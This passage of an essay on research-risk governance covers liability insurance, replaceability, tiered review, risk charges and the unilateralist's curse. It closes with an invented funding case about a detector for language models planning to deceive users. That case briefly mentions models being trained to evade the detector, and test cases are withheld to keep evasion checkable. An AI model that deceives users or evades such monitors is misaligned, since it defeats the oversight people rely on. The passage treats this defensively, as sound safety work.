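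Another option is to give the estimator a reason to be accurate. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) suggests requiring laboratories to buy liability insurance for dangerous experiments. An insurer that set the premium too low would lose money when accidents happened. This should work for moderate accidents, but no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, so insurers would have little reason to price the worst outcomes correctly. Insurance would work even less well for a capabilities externality, since nobody could show a court which paper had made a dangerous system arrive sooner.

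### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Replaceability is a legitimate part of any counterfactual estimate, but it can lead everyone to leave a shared harm out of their calculations. Suppose ten teams are each about to publish a safety paper that reveals the same method for making AI more capable. Each paper has 2 units of safety benefit that no other team would supply. Revealing the method does 100 units of harm, whether one team publishes or all ten do.

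Each team reasons that the other nine will reveal the method anyway, so its own paper does 2 units of good and no harm. All ten publish. Together the papers do 20 units of good and 100 of harm, a net loss of 80, although each team calculated a gain.

The best defence of the discount is that it correctly answers the question each team faces. If the other nine will publish regardless, a team that holds back loses 2 units of benefit and prevents no harm. Attributing the full harm to every team would count 1,000 units when only 100 occurred. It could also lead careful people to abandon useful work without preventing the harm.

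This defence is weaker when one decision could change what several teams do. Fouchier and Kawaoka, for example, could each have said that the other would do the bird flu work anyway, but NIH could have considered both projects together. A funder in that position should count the whole harm once and compare it with the combined benefit. The same applies to researchers setting a norm for their field, because the norm affects all ten teams.

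A lone researcher who can't influence the others should still replace "someone would" with a probability. If nine other teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of publishing, the chance that none of them will is 0.2 percent, so a nearly complete discount is fair. If there are only two other teams, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance that neither will publish is 49 percent, and the expected harm of publishing is 49 units against a benefit of 2. An applicant who claims the discount could name the likely rivals and say how soon they would finish.

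The discount is safest when the information has already been published. Gryphon concluded that new influenza studies posed little further information risk, because scientists had already published methods for producing the dangerous traits. It thought that significant information risk remained for coronaviruses. But authors can also use this reasoning to justify a series of papers that each add a little to what is public. Each author can call the added danger minor, while the next starts from a more dangerous baseline.

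### Whether to take the numbers literally

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take estimates of expected value literally, even when the estimates are unbiased. He reasoned that very large estimates tend to be very uncertain, and that an uncertain estimate should hardly move a donor's expectations away from what is typical. This reasoning resembles the correction for the optimizer's curse.

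Suppose that projects' true values average 0 with a variance of 1, and that the standard deviation of each estimate's error equals the estimate itself. An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, because the larger estimate is less certain and deserves less weight. Karnofsky also worried that taking estimates literally would reward ignorance, since a rough guess of a huge value would rank above a carefully checked modest one. He preferred options that looked good when judged in several ways.

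This is a strong objection to funding a project based on a speculative model's prediction that it will greatly reduce extinction risk. It is weaker as a general rule about research, because the example assumes that extreme values are very rare. If a few projects matter thousands of times more than the typical one, large estimates should shrink less. A warning of catastrophe also should not be shrunk toward zero only because it is uncertain, since wrongly clearing a project could cause irreversible harm.

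The main reply is that people who refuse to calculate still make an estimate. A reviewer who approves an experiment because the laboratory "seems safe" has made a judgement about accidents, spread and deaths that nobody else can see. Farquhar and colleagues prefer explicit risk estimates, even highly uncertain ones, because people can discuss where they disagree and because people judge small probabilities badly by intuition. Lipsitch and Inglesby could challenge Fouchier's factor of 100 for quarantine only because he had written it down.

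Expressing a guess as a number can give it more authority than it deserves. Rozell warns that when data are sparse, "putting a number on a subjective quantity only engenders suspicion". But Karnofsky objected to taking estimates literally, which is compatible with publishing them. Deciding how to adjust them is harder. An analyst who quietly lowers an estimate because it feels too high hides the judgement that the calculation was supposed to expose, so the published version should include the original figure, the adjusted one and the reason for the difference.

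## Procedures that combine rules with estimates

A careful estimate can take days of skilled work, and most proposals don't need one. Rules are quick to apply, but they give wrong answers for projects that their writers did not foresee. Reviewers can use both, as they do under the 2026 US policy on pathogens, where only some classifications lead to a full risk-benefit assessment.

### Tiered review

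In a tiered review, reviewers use a quick rule to clear most projects and prepare estimates only for the rest. This saves work, but it can also increase the number of harmful projects that get through, because reviewers stop a project only if they catch it at both stages.

In the earlier invented example, 10 of 100 proposals were harmful. The rule blocked 8 harmful projects and 18 good ones, while case-by-case estimates blocked 6 harmful projects and 5 good ones. Suppose the rule instead flags those 26 projects for an assessor whose estimates are as accurate as before. If the two stages make independent mistakes, the assessor blocks only about 5 of the 8 flagged harmful projects.

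| Procedure | Estimates needed | False clearances | False blocks | Loss if a false clearance costs 20 | Loss if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0 | 2 | 18 | 58 | 28 |
| Estimate for every project | 100 | 4 | 5 | 85 | 25 |
| Rule flags 26, ordinary estimates | 26 | 5.2 | 1 | 105 | 27 |
| Broader rule flags 40, deeper estimates | 40 | 2 | 2 | 42 | 12 |

In the last row, the rule flags 9 of the 10 harmful projects, and assessors with two and a half times as long for each project catch 8 of them. That procedure does better than all the others, so the first tier should lean toward flagging, and reviewers should spend the time they save on the flagged projects. This works only if extra time makes estimates more accurate. That assumption is worth testing, because the Minnesota counsellors had far more information than the clerk and predicted grades no better.

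The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) suggested a numerical way to flag papers. Peer reviewers would score each risk from 0 to 5 by how likely it is, and a combined average above a preset number could lead to rejection, review by outside experts or stricter conditions for publication. But an average can hide a danger that only one reviewer notices. If one reviewer out of five gives a risk a 5 and the others give it 0, the average is 1. Using the highest score would catch that risk but produce more false alarms, which is acceptable if a flag leads only to a closer look.

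Lone objections seem to be common. For *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) read 25 review histories from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and found that usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. They also traced 446 flagged papers that had been resubmitted elsewhere after a rejection or withdrawal. In 83 percent of cases, the authors had not changed the flagged methods or procedures, though many had changed the wording.

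By the time reviewers flag a paper, the experiments are mostly finished, and reviewers at the next conference may never learn of the flag. Nishi and colleagues recommend reviewing projects earlier and requiring authors to disclose past flags confidentially. Their figure may understate the effect of flags, since some authors may have abandoned a project because of one. They studied concerns such as privacy and discrimination, so the result may not apply to capabilities externalities.

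Tiered review has two other drawbacks. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that ordinary reviewers will fail to flag some papers that need special review, and that the extra stage can delay decisions. A funder can measure how many flags its reviewers miss by sending a random sample of cleared projects for a full estimate.

### Break-even questions

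A reviewer may not know whether a paper would bring dangerous AI forward by 2 days or by 40, but may still be confident that the answer is below 60. If the project's break-even value is 60 days, that is enough to decide. With a break-even question, reviewers judge only whether a factor is above or below its break-even value, so they don't have to settle disagreements that wouldn't change the verdict. Three reviewers who would guess 2, 10 and 40 days all agree that the figure is below 60. If the break-even value were 20 days, they would disagree, and the funder would know which factor to investigate.

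The drawback is that the answers don't show how far the factor might be from the break-even value. Suppose that value is 60 days, and a reviewer sees a 90 percent chance of 5 days and a 10 percent chance of 1,000. The reviewer would correctly answer "probably below 60", although the average is about 105. It is safer to ask whether even the highest plausible value is below the break-even value, and to require a full estimate if it isn't. The break-even value depends on the project's other uncertain factors, so whoever calculates it should use pessimistic values for those.

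Reviewers who know which answer clears the project may also lean towards it. A funder can make this harder by asking about several values without saying which one decides the case.

### Independent assessors and scored forecasts

Applicants and outside experts can differ widely in how many ethics issues they identify. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues, and independent experts then screened the proposals chosen for funding. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, examined 4,936 proposals that the experts had cleared with conditions. The applicants had listed about 8,000 issues and the experts about 18,300.

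That comparison exaggerates how much applicants miss, because it leaves out proposals that the experts cleared without conditions. The experts may also have raised some trivial issues. Still, the comparison supports having someone other than the proposer make the estimate, which reduces false clearances caused by optimism or inattention. However, an outsider takes longer to understand the work and may be too cautious if blamed only for false clearances.

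Recording the assessor's forecasts and scoring them later can reveal whether they were too high or too low. Nobody can score a project's net effect, but assessors can observe some parts of it, such as whether a capabilities paper uses the method within two years. Checking whether another team publishes the same result within a year partly tests whether the project was replaceable.

If an assessor gives each of 50 unrelated events a 10 percent chance, about 5 should happen. If 12 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and the funder should adjust that assessor's estimates upwards. The funder will have less evidence from blocked projects, because it can't observe whether a method would have spread if nobody developed it.

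### Deciding in advance what to publish

A team that finds something dangerous has already spent months on the work and wants credit for it, which creates pressure to publish. Deciding beforehand what to do with such a result reduces the influence of that pressure. Journals are a weak final safeguard. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals in which none reported refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

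Under Conjecture's policy, the project leader and the coordinator agree on a level of secrecy when a project begins. They record what information that level covers, who already knows the information and who needs to know it. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret is dismissed, including senior leaders. The policy advises against trying to make public information private again, since nobody can reliably take it back.

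An advance commitment can also keep a safety result private after the reason for secrecy has gone. It should therefore specify the conditions for releasing the result, such as another team publishing it, and name someone outside the project to decide whether they have been met. The flagged ICLR papers show why an outsider is useful, since Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then dropped the concessions after rejection.

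### Charging projects for their risks

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, propose including the risk in a project's budget. An independent assessor would estimate the monetary cost of the damage expected from accidents, and the grant would have to cover that sum as well as salaries and equipment. Reviewers would then compare scientific merit with total cost, as they already do, and would not need to put a number on the benefits. This corrects a flaw in ordinary grant review, which can wrongly clear a dangerous experiment because the public bears the risk and it adds nothing to the funder's costs.

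The compulsory insurance discussed earlier is one way to set the price. The law would make laboratories liable for accidents even if they had not been negligent, because negligence can be hard to prove. After poorly maintained drains at Pirbright in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007, prosecutors could not show that any particular party was at fault, according to Farquhar and colleagues. Farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost. Compulsory insurance also deals with laboratories that are too poor to pay for a disaster and so have little financial reason to prevent one.

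Insurance premiums understate the expected harm from the largest disasters. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $100 million a year. If the law caps liability at $10 billion because insurers cannot pay more, insurers expect to pay out only $100,000 a year, and the premium reflects a thousandth of the expected harm.

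Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept a cap and argue that a high one would still make laboratories more careful. However, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the American nuclear industry as a whole carries a large uninsured risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy as much insurance as the market offered, and a later version made them jointly responsible for more than $10 billion beyond that, but they don't have to set the additional money aside.

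Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and collect the charge. It can charge the full $100 million, since the charge is meant to discourage the experiment and need not build up a fund large enough to pay for the disaster. It can also charge for possible misuse, which a court could rarely trace to one paper. However, the assessors have no profit motive to be accurate and may face political pressure. The charge is also only as accurate as the risk estimate, and estimates for risky virus research vary widely. At $10 million per death, they imply a charge per laboratory-year of less than $500,000 (Fouchier), $160 million (Klotz) or $20 billion (the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby).

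Both versions give laboratories a reason to hide accidents if reporting one raises their costs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases. They also suggest setting one price for each category of research to save paperwork, though the safer laboratories in a category would then get no discount.

### When several groups could release the same result

A funder can stop a project only if nobody else will go ahead with it. When several groups could each release the same result, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if every group is unbiased and cares only about the common good.

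If *n* groups judge a harmful release independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For ten groups that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, which gives the 65 percent mentioned earlier.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, gives an example in which internal and outside criticism cuts each group's error rate from 10 to 3 percent. The chance of a harmful release then falls to about 26 percent. Requiring several groups to agree can lower it much further. The table assumes that each group also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a good release harmful.

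| Groups out of ten that must approve | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Under 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | Under 0.001% |
| 3 | 7% | Under 0.001% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 65% |

If any group can veto a release, the most pessimistic group decides, which is the reverse of the curse. A majority vote produces few errors of either kind, but real groups read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10 percent under every rule in the table.

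Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. In the first, the groups share their evidence and reasoning, which is difficult if the evidence is an information hazard. In the second, which requires no contact, each group asks what it should believe if it were the only one in favour of release. For example, suppose good and harmful releases are equally common and every group is 90 percent reliable. A group that favours release should lower its confidence from 90 to 50 percent if one other group disagrees, and to 10 percent if two do.

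The third remedy is for each group to keep its own opinion but defer to the groups as a whole when it acts. The groups could follow an existing law or institution, hold a vote, or each imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until attendees at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

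*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that if groups reason perfectly about their situation, they will not always publish harmful papers, however many of them there are. They still do much worse than a majority vote. Real people also reason imperfectly. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants generally acted alone too often. Some held back because they feared sole responsibility for a bad outcome, especially when few people could act and the stakes were high.

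*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that a principle of conformity would add to the many pressures that already discourage people from acting, such as loyalty, punishment and fear of standing out. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, is one of its examples of people who did good by acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards originality, so scientists need less encouragement to go against their peers.

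The objection is a good argument against habitually dropping any plan that somebody dislikes, which amounts to giving everyone a veto. It is a weaker argument against voting, which blocks almost no good releases in the table. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that society often handles the problem already. For example, a chemist can propose a doubtful drug because later trials will reveal its dangers. Armstrong thinks extra caution matters most for new technologies, weakly regulated fields and small chances of disaster, and that future AI combines all three.

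### One project from start to finish

Suppose a team asks a funder to pay for a year of interpretability research on how a language model plans several steps ahead. The team wants to build a detector that warns when a model is planning to deceive its users. The team's measurements might also show which parts of the model do nothing useful, and companies could use that information to make training cheaper.

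Under the rule, someone outside the team answers the four capabilities questions on the X-Risk Sheet, and the funder reviews any project that gets at least one "yes". Cheaper training counts as a gain in efficiency, which is a "yes", so the funder reviews this project.

**Break-even question.** The funder has published a value of 10 for Christiano's *C*, so bringing capability forward by one day cancels ten days of safety progress. An independent assessor thinks the project would bring safety research forward by 3 days, and by at least 1 day. If the gain is only 1 day, publishing everything breaks even if it brings capability forward by 2.4 hours (a tenth of a day).

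Three reviewers say privately whether the effect could plausibly be larger. Two say no, and the third says yes, citing *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which describes capabilities research that drew on interpretability findings. The paper expresses doubt that this research would shorten AI timelines much, but treats it as evidence that understanding models better can also make them more capable. The funder asks for a full estimate.

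**Estimate.** The assessor estimates a 10 percent chance (range 2 to 30 percent) that the measurements would give companies a usable shortcut. The shortcut would save them 10 days, but they would probably have found much of it themselves, so its counterfactual impact is 4 days. Publishing everything therefore brings capability forward by 0.4 days on average and cancels 4 days of safety progress.

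The team could instead publish the detector and keep the measurements private. Ten people would know the measurements. If each has a 99 percent chance of keeping the secret, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent. The assessor adds another 10 percent for the chance that outsiders work out the measurements from the detector. The table gives each option's effects in days of safety progress.

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Net effect | Range of net effect |
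|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 3 | 4 | −1 | −9 to +2.2 |
| Publish only the detector | 2.4 | 0.8 | +1.6 | 0 to +2.2 |
| Share the detector privately | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Refuse the project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges include only the uncertainty about the shortcut. Publishing only the detector would also break even with a benefit one third as large, or with *C* at 30. The funder approves the project on that plan after checking that no harmless proposal offers more than 1.6 days for the same money.

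**Publication decision.** Before starting, the team agrees to test the shortcut on a small model. If it saves nothing, the team may publish everything. If it saves anything, the team keeps the measurements private until someone else publishes them, and the funder's assessor decides whether that has happened.

The test cuts training costs by 5 percent. The assessor raises the chance of a usable shortcut to 20 percent, which lowers the net effect to −5 days for publishing everything and +0.8 days for publishing only the detector. The team then consults two other groups that could build a similar detector. One favours release, but the other objects that companies could train models to evade the detector. With two of the three groups in favour, the team publishes the detector but withholds some of its test cases so that evaluators can still check for evasion.

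The assessor records a 4 percent chance that a company will publicly use the private measurements within two years, and a 50 percent chance that another team will publish the same measurements within one year. Eight months later, another team publishes them. The assessor then scores the second forecast and releases the original team from its commitment.
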